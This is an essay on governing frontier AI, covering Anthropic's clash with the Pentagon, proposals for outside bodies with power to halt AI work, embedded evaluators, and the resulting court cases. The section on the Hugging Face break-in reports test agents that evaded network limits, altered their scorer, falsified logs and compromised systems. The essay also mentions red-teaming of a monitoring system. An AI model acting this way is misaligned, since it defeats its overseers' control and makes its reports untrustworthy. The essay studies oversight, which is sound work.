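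Ball himself told Klein that a ban on autonomous weapons feels more like public policy than a contract term. He said that if the protections mattered so much, Anthropic should have declined the work in 2024 and said it would sell nothing for such uses until Congress wrote the protections into law. That would have answered the charge of making policy by contract, though Ball admits it would have left the military weaker. When Klein objected that a company Anthropic trusted less might have stepped in, Ball replied that none had done so for two years.

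Executives are unelected, and they also profit from their choices. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. Anthropic can answer that its refusal led to its exclusion from military work, which it says cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has confirmed that estimate. The refusal did not deter investors, and when Anthropic listed its shares in November it raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. Some customers may even have preferred a supplier that stood up to the Pentagon. The losses therefore don't prove that Amodei was sincere, but in February he was giving up a guaranteed contract, and risking many others, for a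 benefit he could not count on.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

Apple had claimed the same freedom ten years earlier. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone issued by the county. The phone was set to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter the codes. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction.

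Apple had already given investigators the data it held, including older backups of the phone, but it refused to write the new software. Tim Cook, its chief executive, argued in an open letter that the tool would work on other iPhones once it existed, and that a court order in this case would let the government demand much more in later ones. The FBI replied that it wanted help with one phone, whose user was dead and whose owner, his employer, had consented to the search. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way to open the phone. A week later it had done so and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether it could have compelled Apple to help.

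Anthropic's claim to the freedom to refuse is in some ways stronger than Apple's. Apple was resisting a court order, whereas in February 2026 Anthropic was only declining to sign a contract. The FBI also had a warrant for the phone, while Anthropic objected to the analysis of records that agencies can buy without one. But Apple's position was easier to defend in another way, because it was protecting people who had bought its phones, while Anthropic was telling a paying customer how it could use the product.

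After both refusals, the government found an alternative. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the Pentagon found other models. By September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the developer knows

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mainly because of what it knows about its own models. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic has trained these models and watched them fail, so its warning deserves weight.

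Makers of dangerous equipment, however, usually state its limits and leave the decision to the buyer. Anthropic went further and forbade the use. It could justify this by pointing to the civilians at risk, who have no part in the purchase. But neither of its February statements gives a failure rate or a test result, so outsiders have to take its judgement on trust. The Pentagon also knows things the developer does not, such as how a given weapon behaves and how often soldiers make the same mistakes. Ball sides with the administration here. He told Klein that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready.

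Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that it did not accept. Joint testing would have suited his argument better than a ban, since each side has part of the relevant knowledge. It would also have allowed the restriction to end once the models passed.

Unreliability is a much weaker argument for the other red line, because Amodei's main fear is that Claude would be good at watching a population. A model that confused one person with another would still be a poor tool for that, and it would do real harm to the people it misidentified.

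### Laws that lag behind the technology

On surveillance, Anthropic argues instead that the law is out of date. Ball gave Roberts the example of a weather app, which needs to know where a phone is and often makes its money by selling that information. An agency can buy the data and combine it with satellite images and browsing records. Like Thompson, Ball thinks the amount of labour needed to read it all used to protect people where the law did not. He recalled one intelligence agency saying it would need eight million analysts to properly process what it collected in a year.

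An obvious objection is that an executive has no business deciding which laws are out of date. Amodei himself notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the purchase of such records. Legislators therefore know about the practice and have not stopped it, and the Pentagon can take their inaction as permission. That reads too much into the inaction, since Congress often fails to pass measures that many of its members want, but a company's disapproval is no better a guide to what Congress intended.

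Amodei answered, in a recording that Klein played to Ball, that these questions are Congress's job "in the long run", which would mean the red line only applies until Congress acts. Ball warned that by "the long run" Amodei probably means a year or so, while officials in Washington take it to mean 10 or 15 years.

If the restriction is a stopgap, it should lapse once Congress has decided, whatever Congress decides. But Anthropic's statement of 27 February calls mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, and a company that believes this would presumably still refuse if Congress expressly authorised the practice. It could refuse as a matter of conscience, and courts might agree that the practice violates those rights, but it could no longer say that it was waiting for Congress to legislate.

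### More than one party able to refuse

Soon after the Pentagon acted against his company, Amodei said in *An interview with Dario Amodei* that AI was too powerful for either private firms or governments to control fully. Ball, who holds a similar view, told Roberts that American institutions are in poor health and that he has trouble trusting an unchecked executive branch to govern AI. Companies worry him less because they lack the state's monopoly on legitimate violence, and he wondered whether their independence might become part of a new system of checks and balances.

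He also sees a commercial benefit. As a White House official, he used to reassure foreign governments that they would be dealing with Microsoft, whose incentives they could understand, rather than Washington, whose policies swing every few years. Foreign buyers distrust large Chinese technology companies partly because they see them as assets of the Chinese military. If American companies cannot refuse their government, buyers may come to see them the same way.

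Judge Lin wrote in March that many of the outside groups that filed briefs in Anthropic's lawsuit had described wide harm to the public interest, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. Their argument supports a company's right to criticise the government and negotiate with it without fear of punishment, but it has less bearing on whether the company's terms are good.

How much one refusal can check a government depends on what other companies do. The Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI, and Ball said in March that OpenAI's agreement seemed to lack Anthropic's contractual protections. OpenAI was relying on technical safeguards, such as a model that could recognise and decline a request for mass surveillance. But on 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national-security work, in which it said its contracts permit no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous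 weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it rejected from Anthropic. How similar the limits are depends on how their terms are defined, and definitions mattered in Anthropic's case too. Still, this is the best evidence that a refusal can do more than send the customer to a competitor. OpenAI also says in its principles that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

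A company can act as a check only if it keeps its commitments, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). On the day the new version took effect, Hegseth met the company to demand that it give up its red lines (Albergotti, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, 2026).

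Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, connected the two events. In her office's *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), she called reports that the company was retreating from its safety commitments under pressure from Hegseth "deeply troubling". The timing is poor evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because Hegseth was asking for different military terms and the pledge concerned the development of new models. A reasonable argument for the new condition is that a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one.

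The episode still weakens the case for relying on companies. Anthropic made the pledge, then dropped it when it judged that circumstances had changed, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Its executives could drop the red lines in the same way. They have so far kept the red lines under much heavier pressure, which counts in their favour, but the public cannot make them continue.

At the end of November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by six weeks, until January 2027, according to the Russian-language InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that the company moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, and that it might extend the delay after a review in January. Six weeks is a real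 sacrifice when a few months often separate the leading American developers. Anthropic put its lead over the main Chinese companies at six to 12 months. But it chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the time was well spent. Amodei also asked the US government to require by law independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

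## The case for independent bodies with power to stop

Voters see little of what a president does with military AI, and nobody outside Anthropic can make the company keep its red lines. Some writers conclude that someone independent of both executives and presidents should be able to halt a training run or a release. Amodei came close to this view in June 2026, when he called for a government agency that could block dangerous models or pull them from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He modeled the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before airlines may fly them.

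Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *Who Can Say No?*. They claim that people give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than having it taken from them, until nobody in an organisation is in a position to say no. They ask companies to say who could make them slow down, but don't ask them to slow down. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which are among the paper's recommendations.

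### What counts as control

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control in this sense.

The paper separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or shut down a system. Institutional control means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. A shutdown command does little good if everyone allowed to use it would lose a bonus by doing so, and a supervisor with full legal authority cannot stop a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers. The paper addresses institutional control and assumes technical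 control, which is a large assumption given that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

They put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier models:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

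A communications department could answer all of these questions with pleasant generalities, so the paper sets four requirements. An answer must name a person who owns the decision and give the date the arrangement takes effect. It must also include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and describe a stop that somebody has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass if it admits this. OpenAI's announcements about Astra would fail the first requirement because they didn't name anyone who made the decision.

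### From publication to contract to law

One of the paper's three proposed measures is a written record of every consequential decision, completed before anyone acts on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. It would cover early choices, such as which incidents to class as minor, as well as the final release. A supervisor would read all of it, and the public would get a summary. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior employees could object safely. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

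If something goes wrong, reviewers check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the objections. They do not judge the decision by its outcome, because people who fear punishment for bad luck choose the option that is easiest to defend.

Another measure is an independent team inside each company, with an employee's access and the authority to stop the company from starting a training run above a published size, releasing a model above a published level of capability, or using autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. An objection would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with this authority would not report to the chief executive. The companies would pay for the teams through a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly.

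Under the remaining measure, each company would publish two numbers for every new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to complete a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. The paper concedes that no particular ratio between the two is safe. Its concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems of the last. Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it will finish before it takes the next step.

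A company could publish its records, its two numbers and a list of who holds which power without anyone's agreement. The power to stop needs a contract, because someone outside the company has to hold it. Under the proposal, the contract would take effect only when a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. The proposal also includes an eventual law, because a company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

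The paper's precedent is American banking. Before the country had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, which inspected them when rumours of trouble spread and could suspend or expel any that failed the inspection. Statute took over later. The banks had a strong reason to check one another, because a panic at one could spread to the rest. AI companies share that interest only in part, because an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them, but a rival's delay also wins them customers. The paper presents its fifty historical examples as illustrations of principles, not as proof that the same arrangements would work for AI.

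### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Amodei made a promise that can be tested against these four requirements. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He believed that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

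The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek wider agreements. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and Amodei committed the company to it. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Altman said this was "a great idea, and we will do the same".

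Both companies have begun to act on their promises. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team will stay for only four months.

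NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The number of evaluators measures effort, but it is too early to know how many decisions they will change.

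The promises do much worse on the other two requirements. Amodei and Altman made them in their own names, but for Rosenbacke and colleagues, the owner is the person who must answer if METR objects to a training run and the company goes ahead. The reported terms identify no such person. They cover what evaluators may see and publish, but give them no power to halt anything. *Who Can Say No?*, which appeared in October, found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

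Even the right to publish took some negotiation. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

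OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (both reported in Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

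OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also means the public hears of a danger later. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Judging by the terms so far, he is right, because an ordinary employee does not need the company's approval to talk to a colleague.

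Evaluators who can inspect AI systems but not stop them are still useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. But OpenAI alone decides whether to keep its agents running while it fixes those vulnerabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

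The incident that alarmed Amodei began about two months before anyone understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on an account by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They altered the program that scored them, falsified their own activity logs, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

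OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI erased the agents' message board while rebuilding the service they relied on. Once the tests resumed, the agents needed only a few days to set up another board.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, came in afterwards. They first got two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They could publish their findings, but they could only have recommended that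 OpenAI keep its agents switched off until they finished.

The case for a stop is strong here, but less direct than Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. In May, OpenAI's staff could presumably have halted the tests, but they didn't understand what was happening and saw no reason to. An outsider with the same information might have seen none either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the break-in to justify a stop on letting agents operate outside a test environment, but nobody at OpenAI decided to let these agents out.

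An outside body's power to stop the tests would have mattered most when they restarted. A supervisor whose approval OpenAI needed could have asked what the agents had been doing on the old service, and kept the tests off until somebody knew. The supervisor's power to stop training runs and releases should therefore extend to restarts after an unexplained incident.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, describing the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to do what evaluators can only suggest, but Bonta sued four months after the break-in.

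### What state laws add

State law has so far mainly required disclosure. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards that report each model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and a published review by at least one qualified independent evaluator. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, provides for annual audits.

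An auditor's power depends on who appoints it and what happens after a bad finding. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would hire its own evaluator, though governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they were funded. A bad review would embarrass the company and might alert customers, investors or prosecutors. Only an agency like the one Amodei described in June could then keep the model off the market.

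Two California bills took different approaches to these questions in the versions legislators considered in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and certification would help them defend themselves in some lawsuits over injury or damage. A developer that failed would lose this legal protection but could still release its model. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would accept reports of misconduct by auditors. Neither bill gave auditors the power to stop a developer, but SB 813 at least gave a bad finding legal consequences and let a public official decide who was qualified to make one.

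An annual audit can establish whether a company keeps proper records, protects its model weights and follows its own procedures. But it is much too slow to govern a release, since OpenAI put Astra on the market two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level.

Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has backed bills in three states. But The Decoder describes those as transparency bills, and a company gives up far less by supporting disclosure than by giving someone else the power to stop it.

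### Who controls the supervisor

Companies and governments can both capture an independent body, but companies can do it more easily because they currently choose their evaluators, decide what those evaluators see, and may later offer them jobs. Money adds to the pressure. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed Enron's condition until both firms collapsed.

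METR reduces this pressure by refusing payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still needs companies to invite it back, and an evaluator that has spent months building a relationship with a company has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

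Regulators with legal powers can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI agency, let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane. Regulators usually delegate this work because the manufacturer knows the product better than they do, and that gap in knowledge is probably wider in AI.

Governments could also capture the body. If the president can dismiss its head, he can press for a ban on a company that has offended him or leniency towards one that has pleased him. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a realistic fear. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, is part of the president's administration.

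Rosenbacke and colleagues try to guard against both kinds of capture. Their independent body would have five to seven named members serving fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No company it judges would have a seat, and no contributor could provide more than 20 percent of its funding. They suggest registering it in a country such as Sweden or Switzerland. The paper is inconsistent about what this body could do. In one part it would only judge companies' answers and publish the results, but in another it could extend an emergency stop.

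Members whom nobody outside can remove are also hard to hold accountable. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would apply equally to seven experts in Stockholm who could halt an American company's work. The experts would at least have the company's consent under a voluntary contract, but they would need a mandate if their power came from a law. A legislature could supply one by defining when they may order a stop, requiring them to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. This would follow Jackson's principle in Youngstown that someone other than the executive should control emergency powers, and elected legislators could still change the rules.

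A supervisor can also fail by being timid. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. So Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review those as well.

### Whether checking can keep up

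In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Evaluators are faster but also take time. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Those intervals include writing, redaction and perhaps waiting for documents, so they overstate the time spent evaluating. Both are still longer than Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run.

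A larger staff would help. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm works in this business, but he has a point, since six people would have to read the company's internal reports while also designing their own tests. Qualified people are scarce, though, and many have worked for the companies they would inspect. AI could do some of the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that the output of his AI assistants was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

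If checking remains slower than building, a company can wait for the checks or go ahead without them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company decide in advance which checks it must finish before going ahead. They compare this to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a preset level. The completeness of a model review is harder to establish than a price, which an exchange can measure instantly, and people can argue about it at length. A rule written in advance still helps, because a company that breaks its own commitment has to explain why in public.

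Waiting is riskier if rivals do not wait, so Amodei would limit any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies. A contract among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so he also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

Even among American companies, an agreement to slow down could run into competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A single company could give an outsider the power to stop its work now. But an independent body would probably need an act of Congress to bind all the leading developers, and its independence would then depend partly on how Congress wrote the act and whether the president respected it.

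## Can a government force a company to comply? The Pentagon and Anthropic

Until Congress passes such an act, a government that dislikes an AI company's terms has to use its existing powers. The Pentagon used or threatened to use several of them against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic sued, so the government had to file its emails and memos in court. They show what officials threatened and did, and the reasons they gave at the time.

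### How the military came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national-security users that has fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a month later Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

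Anthropic hands a finished Claude model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, rather than running it for the military itself. One such contractor, Palantir, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that grew out of Project Maven. After the handover, Anthropic cannot alter the model or switch it off. To update Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the red lines depended on the contract alone.

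### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction first. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two red lines. Starting in early December, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put defence orders first. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

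These threats are hard to reconcile. As Judge Lin later pointed out, a department that expected Anthropic to sabotage its own models would be unlikely to order the company to keep supplying them. Officials could still reasonably have thought Claude was both valuable and risky.

Amodei refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that if the company was unhelpful during those months, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic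 would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The US military used Claude in its operations in Iran, which began the next day.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models that day. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and by Monday the Treasury had announced it was ending all use. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage lenders and has no part in national security, also cut ties with Anthropic.

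Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, with its technical safeguards. In a staff memo that leaked the following week, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". His underlying complaint was that a software safeguard is worth little if the customer can have it changed. That complaint deserves an answer, even though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer.

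The paperwork came after the announcements. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." On Thursday, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

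Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the military code, because it feared that a global market in information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack. The newer one, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, while FASCSA covers the same interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

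A company contests a section 3252 designation by suing in an ordinary federal trial court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco on 9 March. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) therefore asked that court to review only the section 4713 notice.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
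|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld, two votes to one |
| Position on 20 November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

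Anthropic had to defeat both designations to work for the Pentagon again, while the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order and suspended Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. It restored the situation as it stood on 27 February before the posts, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. It had less need of one because the other designation was still in force.

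In August Lin made the ban on these measures permanent. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Her best evidence was Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew when the company began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have taken the same measures over Anthropic's refusal of the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without calling them a danger, and its officials went on negotiating in private while they denounced the company in public. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

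Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no chance to answer the case against it. An answer could have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, which Anthropic cannot do. He repeated the fear in a declaration to the court on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the danger of future updates, and the government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

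The designation failed under section 3252 as well. Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" as references to covert attacks, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The secretary must also decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

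Hegseth's boycott had no legal basis, and the government conceded this. Its lawyers described a much narrower measure than he had announced. They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for the military's national-security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But they refused to accept an injunction against the boycott, and Hegseth never withdrew it.

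An unlawful order of this kind can still work for a while. Several law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have punished a company that ignored Hegseth by quietly rejecting its next bid, and the company would have struggled to prove the reason.

### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit saw the stakes differently from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They also attributed Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay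 Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces.

On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

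According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It did not require hostile intent. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and, according to the majority, Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a fight. Henderson thought FASCSA required the same malice as the older law and would have struck down the designation.

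Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions. This is a better argument than the one about remote sabotage, because removing a usage restriction from a contract does not stop the model from refusing requests it was trained to refuse, and an officer may discover this at a bad moment.

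The evidence for it was thin, however. The refusals were those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had already dealt with them. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the military operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned. If trained-in refusals make a supplier a security risk, the same reasoning applies to other suppliers, including OpenAI, which offered such refusals to the Pentagon as a safeguard.

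The judges disagreed about procedure too. The Pentagon had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, and the majority called this harmless error, according to Mondaq. Lin had refused to excuse similar lapses under section 3252. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself issued nine days before hers, in favour of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, but left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

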